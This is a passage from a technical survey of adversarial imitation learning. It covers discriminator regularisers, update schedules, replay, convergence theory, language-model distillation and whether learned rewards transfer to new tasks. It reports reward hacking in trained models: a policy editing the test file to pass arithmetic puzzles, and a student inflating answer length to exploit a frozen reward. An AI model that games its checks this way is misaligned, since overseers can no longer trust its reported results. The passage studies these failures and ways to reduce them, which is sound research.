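Chirra and colleagues give the clearest example of regularisers lowering performance. They trained policies on the three MinAtar games with four regularisers and with none, using both the GAIL reward and their own DAIL formula. Scores are scaled so that 0 is a random policy's return and 1 is the expert's.

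| Regulariser | GAIL, Asterix | GAIL, Breakout | GAIL, Space Invaders | GAIL, average | DAIL, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

GAIL's average score was highest with no regulariser, but the gradient penalty lowered its score only on Asterix and raised it on the other two games. Much of the gap between the two averages comes from Asterix scores above 1, the expert's level. With every score capped at 1, GAIL averages 0.79 without a regulariser and 0.73 with the penalty. Spectral normalisation did far more harm, lowering the score on all three games.

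DAIL's average score was the same with spectral normalisation as with no regulariser, so spectral normalisation alone cannot explain GAIL's collapse. One possibility is survival bias. If spectral normalisation restricts the logits to between −0.3 and 0.3, the GAIL reward ranges from 0.55 to 0.85, and even the worst behaviour receives 65% of the maximum. DAIL's reward ranges from 0.15 to 0.37, so the worst behaviour receives about 41%. In games where episodes vary in length, a flattened GAIL reward mostly encourages the policy to stay alive.

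The regularisers' settings came from Orsini and colleagues, who had tuned them for simulated robots and mostly for off-policy algorithms. Chirra and colleagues applied them to arcade games with PPO, an on-policy algorithm that learns from fresh samples. The gradient penalty's setting seems to be an exception, since DAIL's scores with the penalty match those from Chirra and colleagues' main experiments, which used a strength of 0.1 on these games. They had also searched for DAIL's formula with the gradient penalty switched on, which may partly explain why DAIL gained from it. The table is good evidence that a regulariser's settings don't transfer reliably between tasks, but weak evidence about which regulariser is best.

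Return also measures a limit's effect on the reward only indirectly. A more direct experiment would save policies of varying quality, train discriminators with different values of $\lambda$ against the same policy, and check how well each discriminator's reward ranks the saved policies. Recording swings within each run would also show how much ranking accuracy falls as stability improves.

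## How often and how fast to update each network

The training schedule limits how far the discriminator can change between policy updates, whereas a gradient penalty limits how steep its output can be. If the discriminator learns too slowly, the policy optimises an outdated reward and can exploit its mistakes. If it learns too fast, it may separate expert and policy samples almost perfectly and leave the policy with a flat reward, or it may change the reward before a critic has adjusted to the previous version.

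Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested the extreme case of slow updates, a discriminator that stops learning. They trained small language models (students) to imitate the answers of GPT-5-Chat (the teacher), with a discriminator that scored whole answers. A student first trained on the teacher's answers for one epoch, a single pass through the data. They then trained the discriminator against the frozen student for two epochs, froze the discriminator and used its scores as the student's reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting this reward with excessively long answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, no such exploitation appeared over thousands of steps.

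### Update ratios and learning rates

The two learning rates and the number of discriminator steps per policy step most directly control how fast each network changes. When steps are small, taking more discriminator steps is nearly interchangeable with raising the discriminator's learning rate, because three steps change the network about as much as one step at three times the rate. Several small steps take more computation than one large step, but they average over several batches and are less likely to overshoot.

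The two-action model shows what extra steps do. There, $q$ is how much too often the policy chooses A, and $w$ is the gap between the discriminator's values for A and B. With a step size of 0.05 and no extra pull, each discriminator step removes a fifth of the distance between $w$ and its ideal value of $-q$. After $n$ steps, a fraction $a = 0.8^n$ of that distance remains. Suppose the policy then learns from the result and changes $q$ by $sw$. The mismatch dies out only if

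$$s < \frac{2(1+a)}{1-a}.$$

The table gives the long-run change in the size of the mismatch per round.

| Discriminator steps per policy step | Small policy step ($s=0.5$) | Large policy step ($s=2.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11% | −11% |
| 3 | −28% | −28% |
| 5 | −43% | −43% |
| 10 | −63% | +2% |
| 20 | −51% | +45% |

When the discriminator takes one step per round, it lags and the swings fade slowly. A few more steps help, but with the large policy step, too many make training unstable because the reward then reflects the full mismatch in every round and the policy overcorrects by 150%. Fewer steps weaken the reward, which happens to offset the oversized policy step.

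If the policy learns from the previous round's reward instead, the limit becomes $s < 1$ no matter how many steps the discriminator takes. A critic causes a similar delay, so extra discriminator steps probably can't make up for a slow critic.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared 1 and 10 reward updates per policy update on Hopper and two simpler control tasks, and found similar performance. This is weak evidence that the ratio doesn't matter, because they tuned the step sizes for the best result, which could compensate for a change in the ratio. They also froze all but the last layer of the reward network at random values, which limited its capacity to overfit. They trained all layers of the reward network only in a test with one reward update per policy update. This performed slightly better, but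 training was less stable and took longer.

### Warm-up

An untrained discriminator gives arbitrary scores, and a policy that learns from them can lose any skill it started with. A warm-up phase trains the discriminator before the policy starts using its reward. The policy can also be pretrained, usually by behavioural cloning, so that its samples overlap with the expert's from the start.

Chi and colleagues tested the two kinds of warm-up separately with a student of 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the answers.

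| Training | Main test set | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the teacher's answers | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Adversarial, both warm-ups | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial, no student warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Adversarial, no discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without the discriminator's warm-up, adversarial training did slightly worse than supervised training alone, which is consistent with a bad early reward damaging the student. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered scores by less, and Chi and colleagues attribute that drop to a discriminator that could easily tell student from teacher early on. It also gave the student one less epoch of supervised training, which could explain part of the drop. The differences are only one or two points and have no error ranges, but both sets of tests favour keeping both warm-ups.

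*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to pretrain the reward as well as the policy. In its setting, the log of the expert's action probability, $\log \pi_E(a|s)$, equals the true reward up to a shaping term, which does not affect which policy is best. Behavioural cloning already estimates these probabilities, so the cloned policy can provide an initial reward with almost no extra computation. The proof bounds the initial reward's error by how far the cloned policy is from the expert, so better cloning leaves less for adversarial training to correct.

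### Freezing a discriminator that is winning

A cruder control is to skip the discriminator's updates while its accuracy is high. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, do this when training language models on human demonstrations. They update the discriminator only while its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%. (The threshold in *KlaskTron-IL* was 75%.)

How often such a rule applies depends on how different the policy and the expert are. On equal numbers of expert and policy samples, an ideal discriminator has an accuracy of

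$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\sum_{s,a}\big|\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big|,$$

with both occupancy measures scaled to sum to 1. For the 50/50 policy and the 70/30 expert in the worked case, this is 60%, so an 80% threshold would never stop the updates. The rule matters mainly early in training, when the two kinds of behaviour hardly overlap.

While the discriminator is frozen, the reward is fixed and the policy may learn to exploit it. This tends to correct itself, because a policy sample that scores above ½ counts as a classification error, and enough of these errors lower the discriminator's accuracy and restart its updates. The correction fails if the discriminator relies on something the policy can't change, such as the colour of a robot's gripper. Its accuracy then stays high whatever the policy does, so it stays frozen and the policy keeps training on an uninformative reward.

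### Replaying old samples

A replay buffer slows the reward's drift because the discriminator's training data changes less from round to round. It also keeps training the discriminator on failures that the policy has recently stopped making but could make again. The drawback, as in DAC, is that the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of past policies instead of the current one.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested this trade-off directly. Like Chi and colleagues, they trained students to imitate GPT-5 Chat from its text alone. Their discriminator learns from pairs, each containing a teacher's answer and a student's answer to the same prompt. They replaced a share $m$ of the new pairs with pairs from earlier in training. If $\tau$ is the teacher's distribution of answers to a prompt, $\pi$ the current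 student's and $h$ the older students', the ideal reward is

$$r = \log\frac{\tau}{(1-m)\pi + m h} + \text{constant}.$$

Ma and colleagues give an example with two possible answers, A and B. The teacher gives answer A 80% of the time, the current student 20% and the older students 50%. A's reward exceeds B's by 2.77 when all the pairs are new, and by 2.01 when half come from older students. Ma and colleagues see the smaller gap as protection against overreacting to a single version of the student.

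The mixture can also give the gap the wrong sign. Suppose the student overshoots and now gives A 90% of the time, while the older answers are still 50% A. New pairs alone give a gap of −0.81, which correctly favours B. The mixture is only 70% A, so the gap is +0.54 and the reward pushes the student further towards A. Ma and colleagues limit this problem by storing only recent pairs, so that the stored answers soon reflect the student's current behaviour.

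They also prove that old pairs make the reward more accurate if they reduce its variance by more than the squared bias they add. This follows almost directly from the definition of mean squared error, so what matters is whether the condition holds. It may not, because the old pairs replace new ones in a batch of fixed size, so the variance won't necessarily fall.

The experiments suggest the trade is often worthwhile. Ma and colleagues trained two students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, drawing half of each discriminator batch from past pairs. They evaluated the students on four sets of prompts with three judges. Average scores were 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher than with new pairs only, for the same discriminator compute. In total, distillation improved the students' scores by 1.7 to 5.3 points, so replay accounted for a substantial part of the gain.

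The discriminator's accuracy on new answers also fluctuated less, and fell below chance once instead of six times. Accuracy below chance means the discriminator scores the student's answers above the teacher's more often than not, which would happen if the student had learned to exploit an outdated reward. This comparison is better evidence for replay than DAC's success, because only the source of the discriminator's samples changes.

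### Keeping the discriminator near its best response

Convergence theorems for adversarial imitation mostly describe a discriminator that can keep up with the policy. Two properties make this possible. When the policy moves a little, the best discriminator for it should also move only a little, say by at most $K$ times as far. And each discriminator step should remove a fixed share of the remaining error, leaving a fraction $c$. If the policy moves a distance $\delta$ per round and the discriminator takes $n$ steps, its lag settles at no more than

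$$K\delta\,\frac{c^n}{1-c^n}.$$

With $c=0.9$, the lag is $9K\delta$ for one discriminator step, $2.7K\delta$ for three and $0.5K\delta$ for ten. Halving the policy's step size halves the lag, while adding discriminator steps eventually shrinks it exponentially.

Both properties follow if the discriminator's objective is smooth and strongly concave in its parameters. Strongly concave means that the objective curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The objective then has a single peak, which gradient steps approach quickly.

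Chen and colleagues proved convergence for alternating updates with one gradient step each. Their reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and a penalty of $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on the weights $\theta$ supplies the strong concavity. The theorem requires the policy's step size $\eta_\pi$ and the reward's step size $\eta_r$ to satisfy

$$\frac{\eta_\pi}{\eta_r} \le \frac{\mu}{30L+5},$$

where $L$ depends on how smooth the policy's objective is. With $\mu = 0.3$, the value in their experiments, the reward's step must be at least 17 times the policy's even if $L$ is zero. This number doesn't translate directly into learning rates, because the two steps apply to different kinds of parameters, but the theorem clearly favours a fast reward and a slow policy.

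The result guarantees only a stationary point, where neither side can improve by a small step, so the policy there may not match the expert. The guarantee also covers only the best round of the run, so the last policy could be worse.

Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, proved that the policy can reach the global optimum. Their algorithm takes $K$ reward steps for every policy step (this $K$ is a count, unrelated to the constant above). For the simplest of their four policy updates, the policies' average distance from the best value of the objective after $T$ policy steps is at most of the order

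$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\sqrt{T}} + e^{-(1-\gamma)^2K} + \text{sampling error}.$$

The number of reward steps needs to grow only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. This theorem also constrains oscillation more than the guarantees from Zahavy and colleagues, which cover only a mixture of all the policies. It bounds the average shortfall of the individual policies, and large swings that never died out would keep that average high.

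The theorem's step counts are far from practical, however. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and constants ignored, shrinking the second term by a factor of $e$ takes 10,000 reward steps per policy step. Reducing the first term to 0.1 takes about $10^{14}$ policy steps. A version of trust region policy optimisation with an entropy bonus has a much better rate, with $1/T$ in place of $1/\sqrt{T}$, but even this requires about $10^7$ policy steps. The theorem explains why a modest number of discriminator steps might be enough, but practitioners can't use it to choose that number.

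In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) had already proved that a policy trained with neural networks converges to a neighbourhood of the global optimum. The size of that neighbourhood depends on what the networks can represent. According to Guan and colleagues, the result assumes independent samples, a special linear structure in the environment and very wide networks, which behave almost like weighted sums of fixed features.

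### Theory with the speeds reversed

Some recent theory still assumes that the reward updates faster than the policy. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adds a learned term to an existing reward. Its convergence proof requires this term to update quickly and the policy slowly, so that the term stays near its best value for the current policy.

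Other work instead makes the policy follow the reward. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) judges each reward by the best policy for it. It proves that a single loop of alternating updates with neural-network rewards finds an approximate stationary point, with an error that depends on the network's width. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a similar result and bounds the bias in each reward update by the critic's tracking error, which is the gap between the critic's values and those of the best policy for the current reward. If the reward changes too fast for the critic to track, the reward's next updates would therefore be misleading.

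With an entropy bonus, fully maximising each reward no longer makes the policy jump between always A and always B, as it did in the worked case. The best policy instead chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^r$, which changes smoothly with the reward. If the rewards start out equal, the policy starts at 50/50. Slowly raising A's reward and lowering B's, in proportion to the difference between the expert's frequencies and the policy's, takes the policy to 70/30 and keeps it there.

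Counting updates can therefore be misleading. The algorithm in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* updates the policy and the reward once each per episode, but the policy changes much faster. Each policy update works backwards through the whole task and computes the best regularised policy for the current value estimates, while the reward takes a single gradient-like step.

### Where the assumptions fail for deep networks

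A deep network's objective is not strongly concave in its weights. Two very different sets of weights can give the same output, so the best discriminator isn't unique, and a small change in the policy may move the best weights far from the current ones. If the samples are perfectly separable and nothing restrains the weights, a classifier can keep improving its loss by making its logits larger, so no best discriminator exists.

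Guan and colleagues suggest that a regularisation penalty easily provides the missing curvature, which is true for a reward that is linear in its parameters. For a nonlinear reward, the penalty has to outweigh the reward's own curvature. If the gradient of the reward at each state-action pair changes by at most $L_r$ per unit of change in the parameters, the penalty needs a curvature above $2L_r/(1-\gamma)$, or $200L_r$ at $\gamma=0.99$, to guarantee strong concavity. Such a strong penalty would keep the parameters small and the reward weak. It would also loosen the guarantee on the policy's return, which may fall short of the expert's by as much as the largest value of the penalty.

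The theorems also assume that the reward is trained directly on the difference between the expert's and the policy's average rewards, whereas most discriminators train with a classification loss. The theorems assume plain gradient steps rather than Adam, and fresh policy samples rather than a replay buffer.

The theorems leave out overfitting, which is probably their most important omission for choosing a schedule. Guan and colleagues' algorithm draws new expert trajectories at every reward step, so extra steps only add computation. With a fixed set of demonstrations, extra steps also give the discriminator more opportunity to memorise them. This could explain why the opposite of what the theorems recommend may work better in practice. For example, Orsini and colleagues' unregularised discriminators did best at learning rates 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

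Chen and colleagues treat overfitting in a separate theorem, which shows that matching the demonstrations comes close to matching the expert if the reward class is simple enough. The error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the amount of expert data. The theorem does not cover the order or speed of the updates. To recommend an update ratio for limited demonstrations, a theory would have to weigh the harm from lag against the harm from memorising.

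### Learning to reason from worked solutions

Some of the most detailed schedules come from language-model training. Fanconi and colleagues train models to reason from demonstrated solutions, without an external program to check the answers. They argue that one discriminator step per policy step leaves the discriminator undertrained and its reward noisy, so they take three, and they set the discriminator's learning rate to $10^{-5}$, twice the policy's. They train the discriminator on a buffer of the 50 most recent batches and clip its rewards to a fixed range. The 250-step warm-up is long compared with the 400 steps of adversarial training that follow.

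They tested three models on school mathematics, medical questions and a broad set of academic questions. The best version of their method beat supervised training on the demonstrations in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject. On school mathematics, one 7-billion-parameter model solved 85.8% of the problems after training with their method and 70.1% after supervised training.

That result came from a discriminator that scored only the complete solution. When the discriminator scored every token instead, the same model's accuracy fell to 38.4%. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that scoring every token amplifies the discriminator's mistakes and makes the reward noisier. Three discriminator steps, a buffer and a long warm-up didn't prevent the failure.

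Clipping was the only stabilising measure tested separately. A 3-billion-parameter model solved between 52% and 58% of the mathematics problems across five clipping ranges, and 58% with no clipping. The update ratio, learning rates, warm-up and buffer were adopted without individual tests, so the results can't show which of them helped.

Changing the labels had a far larger effect. Fanconi and colleagues label a policy's solution as a positive example if its answer matches the demonstration's. Without this rule, another 3-billion-parameter model solved 31% of the problems instead of 56%. The rule may also make replay safer, because a wrong solution remains a valid negative example no matter which version of the policy produced it.

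### Adding a discriminator to a verifier

Damani and colleagues use a discriminator alongside a verifier, a program or judge that scores the task itself. The policy's reward is the verifier's result multiplied by $D$, so a wrong answer earns nothing however human it looks. Their schedule combines several measures:

- The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps.
- Both networks then use a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$.
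- Half of the policy samples in each discriminator batch come from a buffer of recent answers and half from a random selection covering the whole run.
- The discriminator trains only on policy answers that pass the verifier.
- Its updates stop whenever its accuracy reaches 80%.

The filter keeps only passing answers because $D$ does not affect the reward for an answer that fails. It also prevents the discriminator from separating the two sides by obvious errors, which would teach it little about style.

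The buffer covering the whole run can shift the point where training settles, much as DAC's buffer could leave the policy at 90% A in the worked case. If the samples from the whole run still average 50% A, the reward favours A until the recent samples reach 90%. The error shrinks as later samples enter the buffer, but it might not disappear in a short run.

The method did well on three tasks. In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones. Training on the verifier alone also improved accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite the code from scratch. In story writing, the share of stories that a judge preferred to human-written ones rose from 2% to 22%, and the stories were much more varied than with the verifier's reward alone.

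In the third task, the model solved arithmetic puzzles but could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the final rate of cheating was about 1%, compared with over 96% after supervised training followed by training on the verifier alone. Cheating rose around step 30, then fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise cheating once it became common. If so, how long the cheating lasts depends on how quickly the discriminator learns, and freezing it too readily could prolong the cheating.

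No experiment tests any of the five schedule measures on its own. A version without the verifier's reward also dropped the filter for passing answers, so it doesn't isolate the filter's effect. The most informative comparison gave the discriminator whole stories instead of short descriptions of them. The discriminator then relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories oscillated widely. A careful schedule evidently does not prevent oscillation when the discriminator has an easy but superficial cue.

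### Which measures have been tested alone

Only some of the measures in these four language-model studies have evidence of their own.

| Study | Warm-up | Old policy samples | Stabilising measure tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | One epoch, both networks | None | Warm-up of each network |
| Ma and colleagues | One epoch, both networks | Half of each batch | Old samples |
| Fanconi and colleagues | 250 steps, discriminator | Last 50 batches | Reward clipping |
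| Damani and colleagues | 20 steps, discriminator | Recent answers and whole run | None |

Papers also differ in the order of updates. Ma et al. and Fanconi et al. update the discriminator first and score the policy's answers with the new version, while Chi et al. and Damani et al. score the answers before the update. In the two-action model, this choice changes the largest stable policy step, so comparing both orders on one task would be an easy and useful experiment.

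All four studies train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO has no critic whose value estimates could become outdated when the reward changes quickly. An update schedule that works for a language model may therefore be too fast for a robot policy trained with a critic and a replay buffer.

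## Whether the final reward can be reused

When only the policy matters, training can succeed even if the final reward is useless. But sometimes people want to reuse the reward. If a robot loses a leg or a goal moves, a policy copied from old demonstrations may stop working, while a reward that captured the expert's aim could be used to train a new policy. To test whether a reward can be reused this way, researchers freeze the discriminator at the end of training, discard the policy and train a new one from scratch on the frozen reward.

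When a GAIL policy matches the expert perfectly, the ideal discriminator $D$ is ½ everywhere, so the reward is constant and cannot be used to train a new policy. Stopping just short of a perfect match doesn't help, because the small differences in reward that remain reflect the last policy's errors rather than the expert's behaviour. Ho and Ermon wanted only a policy, so they did not need a reusable reward.

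### How AIRL keeps information when D is ½

Fu and colleagues built the policy's own action probability into the discriminator:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a|s)}.$$

Training adjusts only $f$. At a perfect match,

$$D = \tfrac12 \;\Longrightarrow\; e^{f}=\pi(a|s) \;\Longrightarrow\; f=\log\pi(a|s)=\log\pi_E(a|s).$$

So $f$ is the expert's log-probability, not a constant. In the worked case it is −0.36 for A and −1.20 for B. Earlier, these fixed rewards gave the expert's 70/30 split when combined with an entropy bonus, so retraining has to include the bonus.

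Before the match, an ideal discriminator gives

$$f(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a|s) + \log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)},$$

where $\rho(s)$ is how often each side visits the state. The worked case has only one state, so the last term is zero and $f$ never moves. All the movement in the AIRL reward comes from $-\log\pi$. With more states, $f$ is too high wherever the current policy goes too rarely. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, make a related objection: an $f$ that depends on the current policy is not a fixed reward.

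### From log-probabilities to a reward that transfers

Even when the learner matches the expert perfectly, $\log\pi_E$ only rewards copying the expert's actions. If a new wall blocks the expert's route, this reward still favours walking into it.

Fu and colleagues give a small example. From state S, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B, and both states lead back to S. The true reward is +1 in A and −1 in B. A reward of +1 for action a and −1 for action b produces the same best policy. But if the two actions swap destinations, a learner following the action-based reward repeatedly goes to B.

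The two rewards have the same optimal policies in the original environment because they differ only by a shaping term, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $s'$ is the next state. Over a whole trajectory the $\Phi$ terms cancel, except the one for the starting state, which the policy can't change. But a shaping term rewritten as a reward for actions is correct only while the actions lead to the same next states as in the original environment.

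AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two trainable parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Since $g$ takes only the state as input, it can't reward particular actions, and $h$ can capture the shaping. After training, the user keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ then equals the true reward $r$ up to a constant. The theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the dynamics are deterministic, and that training reaches the ideal $f$ for an expert who maximises reward plus entropy. Such an expert has $\log\pi_E = r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, where $V$ is the expert's expected future reward, including entropy. Setting this equal to $f$ and rearranging gives

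$$g(s)-h(s)-r(s)+V(s) = \gamma\big(V(s')-h(s')\big).$$

The left side doesn't depend on $s'$, so $V-h$ must be the same for every state that can follow $s$. The last assumption, which Fu and colleagues call decomposability, extends this to all states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either in one step, and the assumption requires a chain of links between every pair of states. Then $V-h$ is constant everywhere, and so is $g-r$.

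The three-state example violates this condition. A and B are linked because S can lead to either, but both lead only to S, so S is not linked to them. With no discounting, rewards of 2 in S, −1 in A and −3 in B explain the expert's behavior as well as the true rewards of 0, 1 and −1, because each round trip from S has the same total under both. If a new environment lets the learner wait in S, the wrong reward makes it wait there forever.

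Random dynamics cause a different problem, because at a perfect match $f$ should equal $\log\pi_E(a|s)$ whichever state comes next, but its term $\gamma h(s')$ usually varies with the next state. Fu and colleagues treat $f$ here as a noisy estimate from a single sample, but their theorem does not cover random dynamics.

### A proposed replacement for the linking condition

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call decomposability overly restrictive and hard to verify. They propose requiring that $P-I$ have rank one less than the number of states, where $P$ is the matrix of the expert's transition probabilities between states. Using random matrix theory, they argue that large environments almost always satisfy this condition, and conclude that AIRL's design does not cause poor transfer.

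The three-state example contradicts this. Its matrix has rank 2, as required, yet the wrong reward above still fits the expert. The paper's proof averages over the expert's actions, which drops the requirement that the equation hold for each action separately. It then treats the unknown right-hand side of a system of equations as zero. The random matrices are also a poor model of a maze or a robot, because they let nearly every state lead directly to every other.

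### A moved wall and a damaged ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions. With a state-only $g$, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a new policy trained on the frozen reward under different transition probabilities was optimal. When $g$ could also depend on the action, the new policy was only slightly better than random.

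They then tested continuous control, starting with a small maze where the learner had to go left around a wall during training and right around it at test time. Only the state-only AIRL reward consistently trained policies that reached the goal. In a harder test, AIRL learned a reward from a four-legged ant running forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs. A new policy trained on the frozen reward learned to turn and crawl, with an average return of 130.3 over five runs, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward.

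A GAIL policy moved to the damaged ant without retraining scored −58.8. This shows that a reusable reward beats an unadapted policy, but it doesn't test GAIL's frozen reward. In ordinary imitation on Half-Cheetah, restricting AIRL's reward to states lowered its return from 1,840 to 892.

Two details of the set-up may have helped. In the continuous tasks $g$ was linear, so it couldn't form a narrow peak around the demonstrations. Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations, because they found that rewards from the end of training overfit the current policy's samples and are hard to optimise from scratch. A new policy is clumsy at first, and the discriminator may not have scored clumsy behaviour for a long time.

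### Retraining from frozen rewards

Ni and colleagues ran the retraining test on four simulated movement tasks, using rewards learned from one demonstration. On Half-Cheetah, a policy trained on AIRL's frozen reward earned −0.03 times the expert's return. But AIRL's original policy had earned only 0.19 times the expert's return on that task and about zero on the other three, where they did not test its reward. Because AIRL had failed to imitate the expert, the result is weak evidence about rewards from successful runs. Ni and colleagues also used their own version of AIRL, built on soft actor-critic. They could not reproduce Fu and colleagues' result on the damaged ant, and copied that paper's figure of 130.3 into their comparison.

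f-IRL keeps the reward in a separate network. Each round trains the policy on the current reward, uses a discriminator to estimate the density ratio, and raises the reward along trajectories where the ratio is high. When the policy matches the expert, the discriminator outputs ½ and the ratio is 1 everywhere, so the updates stop, but the network retains the reward it has learned. Policies retrained on f-IRL's frozen rewards reached 0.82 to 1.02 times the expert's return. An older maximum-entropy method, which has no discriminator, did about as well, at 0.79 to 0.96.

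*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) started from a case where AIRL imitated successfully. AIRL learned from 100 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm reaching goals in a cube 0.2 metres wide. Its frozen reward then trained new policies to a 96% success rate on the same range of goals, before the researchers widened the cube.

| Width of goal region | AIRL, frozen reward | AIRL, original policy | BC-IRL, frozen reward |
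|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 96% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.40 m | 94% | 57% | 100% |
| 0.55 m | 34% | 38% | 76% |

Reusing AIRL's reward worked much better than reusing its policy at 0.40 metres, but no better at 0.55. The 0.40-metre cube fills 38% of the 0.55-metre one, so a reward that worked equally well throughout the smaller cube and not at all outside it would score about 36% in the larger. The observed score was 34%, which suggests that the reward stops working beyond a certain distance.

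BC-IRL trains a reward so that a policy learning from it imitates the expert. After each policy update, it compares the new policy's actions with the expert's and differentiates through the update to find how to change the reward. This requires the policy update to be differentiable with respect to the reward, which rules out soft actor-critic.

In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated arm a known task reward and used an AIRL-style method to learn an additional preference, such as moving at a certain speed. The arm reached the right speed during adversarial training, but a new policy trained on the final reward did not, even with the same task and target. The learned reward's correlation with the true preference was only 0.18.

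### Explaining the failures

The theorem's assumptions can't explain all of these results. Glazer and colleagues' preferences depend on the action or the next state, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. But their environment hadn't changed, so a reward that was merely high for the expert's actions would have been enough.

Incomplete convergence is a good explanation where the original policy was poor, as in Ni and colleagues' AIRL runs, because any mismatch in visited states directly affects the reward through the formula for $f$. Incomplete convergence explains less in Glazer and colleagues' experiment, where the original policy had learned the desired behaviour.

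The best explanation is that the reward was fitted only in states the expert and the recent policies visited. The theorem needs the equation for $f$ to hold in every state, but samples constrain $f$ only in the states they cover. Szot and colleagues show this on a simple navigation task with four demonstrations, where AIRL's reward was high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. From new starting points, new policies ended 0.53 from the goal on average, compared with 0.04 for BC-IRL. With three times as many steps, AIRL's distance fell to 0.08. This suggests that the reward peaked near the goal but gave little guidance on how to get there.

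Adversarial training may not be the main cause of the problem even here. Szot and colleagues also ran an exact maximum-entropy method, which has no discriminator, on this task, and its policies ended an average of 0.36 from the goal. With only three seeds and a standard error of 0.62, this is weak evidence that the objective and the small number of demonstrations matter more.

Others blame the reinforcement learning algorithm for poor transfer. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that AIRL with soft actor-critic transfers poorly, and *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found its reward useful in some transfer tasks but not when the agent's dynamics changed. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to the variance of importance weights, which standard soft actor-critic doesn't use. They recommend learning the reward with PPO and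 using soft actor-critic only for the new policy, and report much better transfer.

The replay buffer is a simpler reason for that advice. If the discriminator's negative samples come from a mixture $\mu$ of old policies but its formula uses the current $\pi$, then in the one-state case $e^f = \pi\,\pi_E/\mu$. Suppose the policy now picks A 70% of the time, as the expert does, while the buffer averages 60%. A new policy trained on the frozen $f$ with the entropy bonus would pick A 78% of the time. Fu and colleagues use samples from 20 past iterations, which introduces the same bias, though a smaller one if the policy is changing slowly.

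### What reuse requires

Learning a reusable reward requires data that rule out wrong explanations of the expert's behavior, which stable training can't provide. Glazer and colleagues got a better reward by varying the demonstrations. When they spread 50,000 trajectories over five targets, instead of using 60,000 for one, the learned speed preference carried over to new targets in the same task. New policies reached 82–93% of the desired speed on those targets, but only 20–50% on other tasks. Training on six tasks with five targets each produced a reward that worked on an unseen task. The arm's average speed was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 without the learned reward, and the correlation with the true preference rose to 0.88.

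Demonstrations under varied dynamics help in a similar way. In the three-state example, if the expert could wait in S but didn't, one set of demonstrations would rule out the wrong reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose which dynamics to demonstrate next based on how uncertain the reward still is. This considerably reduced the number of demonstrations needed to learn a transferable reward.

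Whether the reward can be reused also depends on how the discriminator's training examples are labelled. Fanconi and colleagues label a language model's solutions by their answers and add corrupted expert solutions to the negatives. The discriminator then still has good and bad solutions to separate when the policy writes exactly like the expert, so its output need not end at ½ everywhere. Reusing its scores to choose among 16 candidate solutions raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points. This is an easier test than training a new policy on the scores, because a new policy can search for high-scoring behaviour that none of the 16 solutions contains.

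## Imitation with a reward fixed in advance

Most of the frozen rewards in the retraining tests were learned alongside a policy, and they were least reliable in states that policy seldom visited. The reward can instead be learned from the demonstrations alone, before the policy starts training. This rules out lag and oscillation between the policy and a discriminator, because there is no discriminator. But it has not clearly made imitation more reliable, and several methods that drop the discriminator still use a reward that changes as the policy trains.

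### A reward learned by removing noise

NEAR, the method of Diwan and colleagues, scores transitions from one state to the next, so it needs no record of the expert's actions. It works as follows:

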